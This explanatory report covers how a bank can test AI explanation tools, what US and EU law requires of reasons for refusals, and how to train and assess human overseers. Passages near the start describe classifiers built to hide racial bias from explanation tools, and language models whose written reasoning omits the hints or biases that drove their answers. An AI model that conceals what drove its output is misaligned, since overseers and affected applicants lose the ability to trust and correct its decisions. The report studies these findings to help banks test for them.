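The usual test resets the inputs that the tool named to their reference values and measures how much the score changes. If the tool is right, the score should change more than it does when inputs chosen at random are reset.

FinRegLab, a US research non-profit, and researchers at Stanford University applied this idea to consumer lending in a study first published in 2022. They tested open-source tools and tools from seven companies on credit models of varying complexity. Each tool had to identify the inputs that counted most against applicants the model refused. Some tools reliably found inputs that mattered, even in the complex models. Others did much worse, and tools frequently identified different inputs for the same applicant. Changing only the identified inputs often failed to turn a refusal into an approval, so an accurate explanation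 did not necessarily show applicants how to get approved.

The study gives a bank reason to test its own tool rather than rely on a method's reputation. The result depended on the tool, the model and the people who configured them, and Tool A has its own combination of the three.

A weakness of the reset test is that its result depends on the reference data, as the linear score shows. Resetting history to the average of all applicants gains 36 points and resetting utilisation gains 30, which confirms history as the main reason. Resetting each to the average of approved applicants confirms utilisation as the main reason instead. The test checks the tool's arithmetic against the model but not the reference data. A better check is to run the tool on a model simple enough that people know the right answer in advance, such as the linear score, though a tool that passes may still fail on a complicated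 model.

These tests also work poorly against a developer who wants to deceive. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that based their decisions on race for real cases but used harmless inputs for the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations named the harmless inputs. A bank has little reason to suspect its vendor of this, but an auditor who relies on the vendor's own explanations should know that it is possible.

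Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading plausibility among the limits of current techniques, and add that no metrics are universally accepted for judging whether an explanation is correct or complete. An entry that reads "faithfulness: verified" is therefore almost useless. A better entry would state the test and its result, such as "In 500 refusals, resetting the top reason moved the score by more than resetting a random input in 471" (an invented result). The bank could then see what the vendor tested and examine the other 29 refusals.

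### Written rationales

Tool B has no contributions to add up, so its written rationales need different tests. Experiments from 2025 support the warning by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that an appealing rationale may not be faithful.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer, to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. In the cases where the hint had evidently changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the written steps mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's written steps tended to be longer when they omitted the hint, so an analyst should not assume that a detailed rationale is honest.

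Katie Matton and colleagues used a method that a bank could copy. They changed one fact in a question, such as a person's gender, measured how much the model's answer changed, and compared the result with the facts the model cited in its explanations. In some cases, the explanation left out a fact that had influenced the answer, which hid a social bias.

Other results from the same year are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and checked whether they gave the same answer to both and justified each. They found a rate of such rationalisation of 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the models nearly always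 wrote those steps down.

These findings are compatible. A model that needs written steps to reach its answer will probably show them, but a hint or a customer's nationality can influence the answer without appearing in the text, because using it takes no working out. Many alerts can also be decided without written steps. A model can settle on "close" as soon as it reads the file, then give plausible reasons for it. All these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their percentages do not apply to Tool B, but the same methods can be used to test it.

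The bank's engineers could take 200 alerts that Tool B proposed to close and change one fact in each, such as the customer's country of birth. Suppose the proposal changes to "escalate" in 40 of them, but the rationale mentions the changed fact in only 6 of those. In the other 34, the analyst would have read reasons that left out a decisive fact. The record for Tool B should include results like these, along with the model version, the instructions the bank gave the model, and whether the tool writes its reasons before or after it chooses a proposal. If the AI company updates the model, the bank has to run the test again.

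Another way to make a written rationale checkable is to include citations to the file. If Tool B's rationale is that a payment matches an earlier invoice, the analyst can open the cited invoice. This establishes that the reason is true and perhaps sufficient, but not that it drove the model's proposal. A true and sufficient reason may be all the bank needs to close an alert, since the analyst signs the decision, but it is not enough to refuse credit in the US.

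### What a US lender's reasons must match

Regulation B requires lenders to give the reasons for the particular refusal. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI or Complex Credit Models* (2023), a law firm's alert, quotes the official commentary, under which these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that is true of the applicant still breaks this rule if it played no part in the decision. For example, a lender may not cite an applicant's short credit history if the model gave it no weight.

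Under the commentary, a lender must include any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary also allows the letter to name a factor without stating how or why it counted against the applicant.

Under the commentary, where a lender combines a score with a person's judgement, the reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose Tool A passes an applicant but the credit officer refuses her because her employer is about to close. The letter must give the officer's reason. If the software automatically prints Tool A's largest negative contributions, the letter will be wrong even though every contribution in it is faithful to the model. The officer has to catch this error because the tool cannot detect it.

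Two CFPB circulars had applied these rules to AI. According to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), Circular 2022-03 warned that a lender may violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by using a model so complex that the lender cannot state why it refused someone. Circular 2023-03 said that lenders using AI may not rely on the bureau's sample checklist when the reasons on it do not fit the case (CFPB, 2024).

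CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew in one notice on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's summary, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice did not question the content of any of the documents. The circulars only interpreted the statute and the regulation, which still require specific and accurate reasons, so the withdrawal gave lenders no good reason to stop testing whether their explanations are faithful.

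The CFPB has also cut back Regulation B itself. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit of 29 October over three protections that the bureau eliminated or narrowed. The bureau's 2025 proposal for those changes covered discriminatory effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, but not the adverse action notice.

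A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relies on a consumer's credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. CFPB (2023) notes that lenders must list these factors in order of their effect on the score, so a tool that swaps its top two reasons on a repeat run is a problem even if it always finds the same four. When the Federal Reserve (2011) amended the commentary to Regulation B, it made clear that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty under that regulation. For example, a bank may refuse someone with a mediocre credit score because of her income, which the score does not include.

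### What the EU rules require

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court observed that this score did not fit the profile on which the operator had refused her.

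On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case (C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to a solely automated decision to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Even if the processing was complex, the company therefore had to explain how it obtained the result that the operator used, including why it differed from the one she received.

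An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. For profiling, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also highlights this point.

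The applicant who scored 548 could be told, for example, that with utilisation of 38% instead of 70% she would have scored 580 and passed. This explanation uses no reference data, which removes one source of dispute, but it depends on the pass mark in force that day and on which inputs the tool was allowed to change. If utilisation were fixed, she would have needed more than eight years of history instead of three, which is accurate but doesn't help her. A lender that explains refusals this way has to record the pass mark and the permitted changes instead of the reference data.

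A simple explanation is also harder for her to verify. She cannot confirm the 38% without the model, and the company may regard it as a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that in such a dispute the company must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance. A lender therefore needs a short explanation for the applicant and a record that supports it and would convince a court-appointed expert.

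In its earlier SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. This limits the bank's ability to argue that its decisions on Tool A's cases are not solely automated because a credit officer makes them. SCHUFA involved a separate scoring company, but a bank whose officers almost always follow the score would be unwise to rely on that difference.

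Article 86 of the AI Act will give people significantly affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, even when the decision is not solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Because it covers only high-risk systems, applicants can count on it only from 2 December 2027.

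Article 86 requires the bank to explain a decision in which the score played some part. A feature attribution explains only the score, so the bank also needs to know how the officer used it, because that determines how large a part it played. The vendor cannot supply information about the officer's use of the score, however good its tool.

### Voluntary standards and supervisors' expectations

None of these laws sets a test that an explanation must pass. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed terms for one in 2021, in NIST IR 8312 by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues. The report sets out four principles. A system should give evidence or reasons for its output, the intended audience should be able to understand them, they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for.

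Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. When a model wrongly refuses a good borrower, an officer has the best chance of noticing the mistake if the tool accurately explains the refusal. A vendor that records both kinds of accuracy avoids the ambiguity in Article 13. The fourth principle is a reason to record known failures by type of applicant, because both the score and its explanation are most doubtful for applicants who least resemble those in the training data.

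ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, sets out what different groups need from explanations and which methods may meet those needs over a system's life. It is voluntary and sets no minimum level of faithfulness. A bank can use it to ask a vendor why it chose its explanation method, but following the specification does not show that the vendor's explanations are accurate.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that a financial firm's model documentation and validation reports should show how the firm has dealt with explainability in high-impact uses, in enough detail for a supervisor to assess why the model made a specific prediction. Because one explanation method may not be enough for a complex model, they suggest that supervisors might require several. Explainability is harder to document when the model comes from another firm. They cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the respondents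 only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Under guidelines from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, a third-party model is unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it. US guidance at the time instead let banks adjust their checks on such models.

Their most contested proposal would let firms use some complex models that fall short of explainability standards, if those models perform clearly better and the shortfall is limited. In exchange, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent repeatability tests, automatic shut-offs and stronger human oversight. A strict rule could also hurt borrowers, because a lender that predicts default more accurately may be able to approve people it would refuse using a simpler model.

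The last of these safeguards is the weakest because it relies most heavily on the credit officer's oversight when the officer cannot trust the reasons on the screen and so has less to go on. It could still work if the officer has other evidence, such as the application, the credit file and a list of the cases in which the tool tends to fail, and knows how to use it.

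## Choosing, authorising and training the people who oversee the tool

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require the bank to assign oversight of Tool A to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not define these four terms, and Article 26(3) leaves the bank free to organise its own staff. Each term is easiest to understand by looking at what goes wrong without it.

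### Competence, training, authority and support

Competence includes being able to judge a case without the tool. Suppose Tool A counts a freelance translator's irregular income against her. An experienced lender would add up her invoices for the year and might find that she earns enough. A recruit who knows only the software would have no grounds for disagreeing with the score and would follow it.

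Training has to cover the particular system, because even an experienced lender may never have seen a feature attribution. They could misread the "+10" beside a short credit history and confidently give the applicant bad advice.

Authority is the power to act on a doubt. A well-trained officer may see that a score is wrong and still need a regional manager's permission to depart from it. If the manager takes two days to answer and usually says no, the officer will soon stop asking. Tool A's "Decide differently" control needs no approval, but the bank's lending policy could still require it, so the bank has to check both. Some limits are reasonable. A bank may not want one junior officer to approve a large loan that the model rates as very risky, so it could require a second signature above a certain amount while still letting any officer hold a letter.

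Support means time, advice and protection from being penalised for disagreeing with the tool. An officer who must clear 60 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. If checking a credit file takes ten minutes, the officer will have to skip some checks, however good the training was. The Dutch data protection authority warned, in an announcement carried by Privacy-Web, that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. Its final guidance on human intervention covers technology, design, process and governance as well as people, according to the summary in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

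The bank must also decide when the overseer steps in. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, compares two arrangements in its guide to human oversight. In one, a person validates each action before it takes effect. In the other, the system acts and a person can reverse the result later. AESIA usually recommends the first for high-risk systems, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. The credit officer's role fits that advice. If the bank instead sent refusals automatically and sampled them afterwards, its overseers would need to spot patterns across hundreds of letters, which is a different skill from judging one application.

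### A syllabus for Tool A

Article 14(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. The vendor has to design Tool A accordingly. But a stop button is of little use to an officer who has never practised using it, so the bank can use the same list as a syllabus for the training that Article 26(2) requires. The Act sets no pass marks, so those below are illustrative.

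| Ability in Article 14(4) | Exercise | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits | Sort 20 applications into those Tool A can handle, those that need a check of the credit file, and those outside its purpose | 18 of 20, with no business loan accepted |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Decide 40 old cases in a test environment, 8 of them with planted errors | Catch 7 of the 8, and challenge at most 3 of the 32 sound cases |
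| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Explain 10 screens in plain words, including 2 whose contributions do not add up | 9 of 10, including both faulty screens |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Decide 10 cases whose files contain facts the model lacks; in 4 of them the score should stand | 9 of 10, with a reason for each override that a colleague can follow |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Respond to a simulated fault that puts the same reason in every letter | Suspend Tool A within 10 minutes and keep back every unsent letter |

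For (a), officers can keep the vendor's instructions open, as they would at work. They need to know that the instructions include a warning about when the top reason is unreliable, and where to find it, but they don't need to memorise that it applies to applicants with less than six months of credit history.

One of the faulty screens in (c) might show an average of 8%, contributions of +12, +7, +4 and −2, and an estimate of 34%. The numbers add up to 29%, so the officer should select "Hold reasons". Another screen could come with an applicant's question about whether paying off her cards would lower her estimate by the 9 points shown beside "high card balances". A good answer is that it may help, but the tool does not show by how much.

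The cases in (d) where the score should stand matter as much as the others. An officer might be tempted to approve a loan because the applicant wrote a charming letter or reminds him of his sister. Such overrides can bring back the discrimination that a lender hoped a consistent model would reduce. The trainer could also play a manager who asks why the queue is moving so slowly. If officers give way because their real manager would react the same way, the bank has a problem with authority or support that more training won't fix.

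The drill in (e) should teach officers to tell a fault in one case from a fault in the system. An officer who sees one strange reason should choose "Hold reasons", but if the same reason appears in 30 consecutive letters on the morning after an update, the officer should choose "Suspend". The bank may then have duties under Article 26(5). A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed must suspend it and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Officers do not have to notify the authority themselves, but they must know which colleague does. The drill should also include an hour of lending without Tool A, since officers who have never worked without it will hesitate to switch it off.

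### Planting errors

The exercise for automation bias borrows from AESIA, which suggests that a system include a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. In one of AESIA's examples, a system that helps award public aid proposes an amount out of line with a family's income. The official has to spot the mistake, mark it as an error and enter the right range.

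The vendor would build the mode, and the bank would use it before launch and in training. AESIA wants it available only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could turn into a real one. The guide is not binding, so the bank should ask for the mode before signing the contract. If it can't get the mode, the bank can alter copies of old cases by hand. AESIA last revised the guide in December 2025 and planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus, which did not change the wording of Article 14(4).

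For Tool A, suitable errors include a "missed payment" that does not appear in the credit file, contributions that do not add up, and a monthly income entered as an annual one. An attribution that adds up and fits the file but is wrong about what drove the model is unsuitable, because the officer cannot detect the error from the screen. Only the vendor's or the bank's faithfulness tests can find it, so failing an officer for missing it would not measure the officer's ability.

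The pass mark limits false challenges because an officer could otherwise catch all eight errors by rejecting every output. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, advises organisations to teach staff about this kind of unwarranted distrust as well as over-reliance on automated output. It also recommends training in the basics of machine learning, the limits of these systems, and how to use them to support judgement rather than replace it. The guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the UK's rules on automated decisions, so its legal passages need checking against the new law, but its training advice does not depend on those passages.

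Eight planted errors make a short test, and a weak officer can pass it by luck. Take an officer who catches 70% of errors in the long run. The chance of catching at least seven of eight is:

8 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3 + 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.26

So about one in four such officers would pass. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 18, only about 4% would. An officer who catches 95% of errors would pass the short test 94% of the time and the long one 92% of the time, so the longer test screens out far more weak officers and fails only a few more good ones. These figures assume that all the errors are equally hard to spot and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another. If there is one error in every five cases, the longer test needs 100 cases, which the bank could spread over several sessions.

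An officer who misses an error may be showing automation bias or may not have known enough to spot it. To distinguish the two, the bank can give one group of officers the file alone and another group the file with Tool A's score and reasons. If nine out of ten in the first group notice the wrong income and only five out of ten in the second do, the tool is probably drawing attention away from the file. Groups of ten are small, so the bank would want to repeat the comparison before redesigning the screen.

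Even officers who do well on the test may do worse in daily work, because errors were more common in the test and they knew they were being watched. Experiments on real reviewers therefore matter more than any pass mark.

The bank could give the analysts who use Tool B a similar test, using a draft that cites an invoice for the wrong amount or leaves out the one payment that looks odd. Articles 14 and 26 probably do not require this, but planting errors is one of the few ways to find out whether analysts read the drafts they sign.

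### The wider duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act covers far more people than Article 26(2). It applies to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, and to anyone who operates or uses an AI system on their behalf. If the bank outsources some of its alerts to a contractor, Article 4 also covers the contractor's analysts.

The original *EU AI Act* required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the Act now states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a move from a duty of outcome to a duty of effort.

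That contrast is a little too sharp, because the words "to their best extent" already made the old duty partly one of effort. The European Commission had also advised in 2025 that Article 4 did not oblige companies to measure what their employees knew. The stricter wording lapsed before regulators were due to enforce it. The law firm Ropes & Gray reported the Commission's position that enforcement would not begin until 3 August 2026, a week after the change took effect, although private claims were possible earlier.

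The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reasons for the change in recital 8. Stakeholders had reported that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of company, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. These objections concern a rule that covers very different uses of AI, including a florist's chatbot and a bank's credit model.

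Article 26(2) is much narrower than Article 4 because it covers only the people who oversee high-risk systems. When the Commission proposed loosening Article 4 in November 2025, it noted that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. The Parliament and the Council gave no separate reason for leaving the requirements of Article 26(2) unchanged, but they gave deployers some relief by postponing them by 16 months.

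The bank therefore cannot use the softer rule to justify using an untrained credit officer. The sentence about not guaranteeing a specific level limits only the obligation in Article 4, and Recital 91 of the original Act mentions an adequate level of AI literacy as part of what overseers of high-risk systems need. If an officer who has never heard of reference data sends out a wrong reason in 2028, a one-hour webinar for all staff might help the bank show that it complied with Article 4, but it would hardly show that the officer had the training needed to oversee Tool A.

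Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) recommends in *AI literacy* that the wider programme start with a basic understanding of data and AI, move on to the particular systems in use, and then train people for each role. Tool A's syllabus belongs to the last stage. The agency's advice is already based on the new Article 4.

The Dutch data protection authority proposes four steps, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Building AI literacy* (2025) sets out. They would work as follows at the bank:

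1. **Identification.** The bank lists its AI systems, the risks of each, who works with them and what those people already know. It might discover that the complaints team also reads Tool A's reasons and has had no training at all.
2. **Goal setting.** It sets measurable goals, starting with the riskiest systems, and makes someone responsible for each. "Every credit officer passes all five tests before the next release" is a goal that the bank can check.
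3. **Implementation.** It runs the training, tells staff where it uses AI, and gets the board to understand the subject and pay for it.
4. **Evaluation.** It checks whether it has met the goals, reports the results to management and adjusts the programme.

The authority wrote this in October 2025, under the old duty, but the steps suit a duty to support literacy just as well. The last step seems to be the hardest. Only a small share of the organisations that answered the authority's call for input were monitoring their progress, even though the authority assumed that many respondents were ahead of other organisations.

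### What the training record should hold

Neither Article 4 nor Article 26(2) expressly requires a training record. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping one because a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. It suggests recording the type, content and length of the training, and who took part. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that an authority may consider a demonstrable lack of AI literacy when it assesses an incident.

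An attendance list may be enough for a general course. ISO/IEC 42001 asks for evidence of competence, and for an overseer that means the result of a test and the version of the system that the test covered. An entry for one credit officer, with invented details, could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Person and role | Officer 114, consumer loans |
| System version | Tool A 4.2, reference data "2025 approved", instructions of 3 March 2027 |
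| Training | Two days in person, course version 5 |
| What the bank tested | Abilities (a) to (e); case set 7 for planted errors |
| Result | Passed (a), (c), (d) and (e). Failed (b) with 5 of 8, then passed with 7 of 8 on case set 9 |
| Authority granted | From 12 March 2027: hold reasons, suspend Tool A, decide differently on loans up to €25,000 |
| Refresher trigger | New model or reference data, three months' absence, a serious error, or 12 months since the last test |

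The failed attempt belongs in the record because it shows which errors this officer tends to miss. The second attempt used a new set of cases, since repeating the first set would have tested the officer's memory.

The version matters because an update can make correct training out of date. If a refit raises the average from 8% to 11%, an applicant whose contributions total 20 points will be at 31%. An officer who remembers the old average will get 28% and hold back a correct letter because the figures don't match. AESIA advises paying special attention to training whenever a new version of the data or the model is introduced. If only the reference data has changed, a short briefing and three test cases may be enough, rather than another two days in a classroom, provided the bank records them.

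Test results are also personal data about employees, so the GDPR applies to them. If the bank used them to set bonuses, officers would have a reason to share answers and hide their doubts. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends an open culture in which employees learn from each other's questions and mistakes. The bank could use individual results only to decide who may oversee Tool A, and discuss missed errors with the whole team without naming anyone.

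### Putting the arrangement in writing

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank will therefore need an assessment for Tool A, but not for Tool B unless Tool B becomes high-risk.

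In the assessment, the bank must describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they may suffer. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight in line with the vendor's instructions, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when any of this changes.

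The Digital Omnibus made the paperwork lighter. Under the GDPR, the bank may already have written a data protection impact assessment, and it can now refer to the relevant parts of that document or copy them in. The AI Office must also develop a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. Copying has a risk. A privacy team may have written only that "a credit officer reviews each case", which leaves out everything that Article 26(2) asks about. A fuller entry, again with invented figures, might read:

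> Fourteen credit officers have passed all five tests on the current version of Tool A. One of them reviews each application before the bank decides. Any officer may hold reasons or suspend Tool A without approval, and may depart from the score on loans of up to €25,000. Above that amount, two officers decide together. No officer handles more than 30 applications a day. Two senior officers are available for questions. If too few trained officers are on duty, decisions wait until the next day.

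An officer who decides 30 applications a day has 15 minutes for each, which is enough to open the credit file when the instructions call for it. The figure also commits the bank to a workload that others can check. If the log shows that seven officers decided 420 applications in one day, they averaged 60 each and spent half as long on each application as the bank had told the authority to expect.

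## What experiments show about people catching AI errors

On paper, the bank's credit officers have the training, authority and time to overrule Tool A. Experiments give some idea of how often people in their position would do so when the tool is wrong. The most important figure is the catch rate, the share of an AI system's errors that the overseer notices and corrects. Many studies report only how often people and AI together reach the right answer. That figure can rise while the catch rate does not change, because people can do well by agreeing with a system that is usually right.

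### Explanations and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people find it easier to spot a bad AI output when they can see the reasons for it. The 1,626 crowd workers in the study judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The study used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so workers could not excel simply by agreeing with it. Some workers saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a written argument.

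Bansal and colleagues found that workers judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time and unaided workers 82%, so oversight can work. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy (88%), but it made workers more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. On both beer reviews and logic questions, workers who saw an explanation of the AI's choice did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

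The result was the opposite for book reviews. Explaining the AI's choice raised people's accuracy on the reviews it got wrong by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that workers learned to rely on the AI less after seeing them. A credit officer may benefit in the same way from errors that are obvious once the file is open, such as a monthly income entered as an annual one. It is much harder to see whether the model is too strict with freelancers. The researchers caution that results from crowd workers may not carry over to experts in high-stakes work.

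In a later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations did less harm but still didn't help people catch the AI's errors. Explanations written in sentences, the form that Tool B uses, raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. At those rates, if the AI were right in 90 of 100 cases, people without explanations would follow 63 of the 90 correct recommendations and fix 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations, they would follow 67 and still fix about 4. A manager would see correct decisions rise from 67 to 71, even though about as many of the AI's errors got through.

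Checking the evidence behind an explanation may be a better habit than reading the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. These are correlations, and the one for explanations was small. People who already distrust a system may also be more likely to check its evidence. Still, an analyst who opens the invoice that Tool B cites might find a wrong amount that they would miss by reading only Tool B's sentence about the invoice.

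### Reading the charts

To use feature attributions, people also have to know what the numbers mean. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP charts, and six used a model designed to be readable without a separate explanation tool. All had a printed tutorial. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, most of them in the data.

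On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only four people questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Only one person noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

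The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and showed some of them deliberately manipulated charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to express suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Participants overall still thought the model was ready for use. Those who used SHAP also read their charts less accurately than those who used the readable model.

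Kaur and colleagues asked people who build models to debug one, not to decide a case. Tool A's screen, with four short reasons, is simpler than a SHAP chart. But credit officers know less about models than data scientists do, so the bank should not expect a leaflet to be enough for them when a tutorial was not enough for data scientists.

Developers have since tried replacing the charts with written explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in live use against money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system turns attributions into text, and analysts reported that sorting alerts took less mental effort than with raw SHAP charts. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to narrative explanations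 that followed a path through the data than to lists of features. They found the lists tiring because they had to work out the suspect's intentions.

These participants are the most like the analysts who use Tool B, but both studies collected their opinions about explanations without measuring how many wrong outputs they caught. The new formats may save effort partly because people check less. A bank that buys such a system because its analysts rated it highly would not know whether they miss more errors than before.

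### Expertise, AI courses and rehearsed failures

Experience with the work offers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

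The veterans did more than twice as well as the beginners when the advice was bad, but they still got most of those cases wrong. Tool A would build trust in the same way, through months of sensible scores. However, the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a bank would accept from a credit model, and the reviewers caution against applying the figures directly to practice. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, because officers would have fewer reminders that they happen.

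People who have taken general courses on AI can also miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

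The physicians given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group used the suggestions, although doing so was optional.

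Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the physicians might have found the same cases hard on their own. The result is still a concern for Tool B, because the participants were professionals, the advice came from a language model, and their training was longer than the two days in the invented record for the credit officer. Physicians in the trial could also ignore ChatGPT, whereas an analyst sees Tool B's draft whenever the tool proposes closing an alert.

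Letting trainees experience failures works better than only warning them, though the benefit is narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and named the fault. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, half of them saw it miss two of ten faults, while for the others it worked perfectly.

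In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses during practice. Experiencing that one miss nearly closed the gap. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time.

At the end the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had not made students doubt its diagnoses. According to Bahner and colleagues, an earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern, in which trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

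The analysis covered only 23 students, and their work on a spacecraft simulator was very different from reviewing a loan file. But the pattern suggests that a bank's tests should include both drafts with a wrong amount and drafts that omit a suspicious payment, because practice on the first kind may not make analysts more alert to the second. People can also check the right information and still miss an error. Of the students who accepted the false diagnosis, a fifth had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

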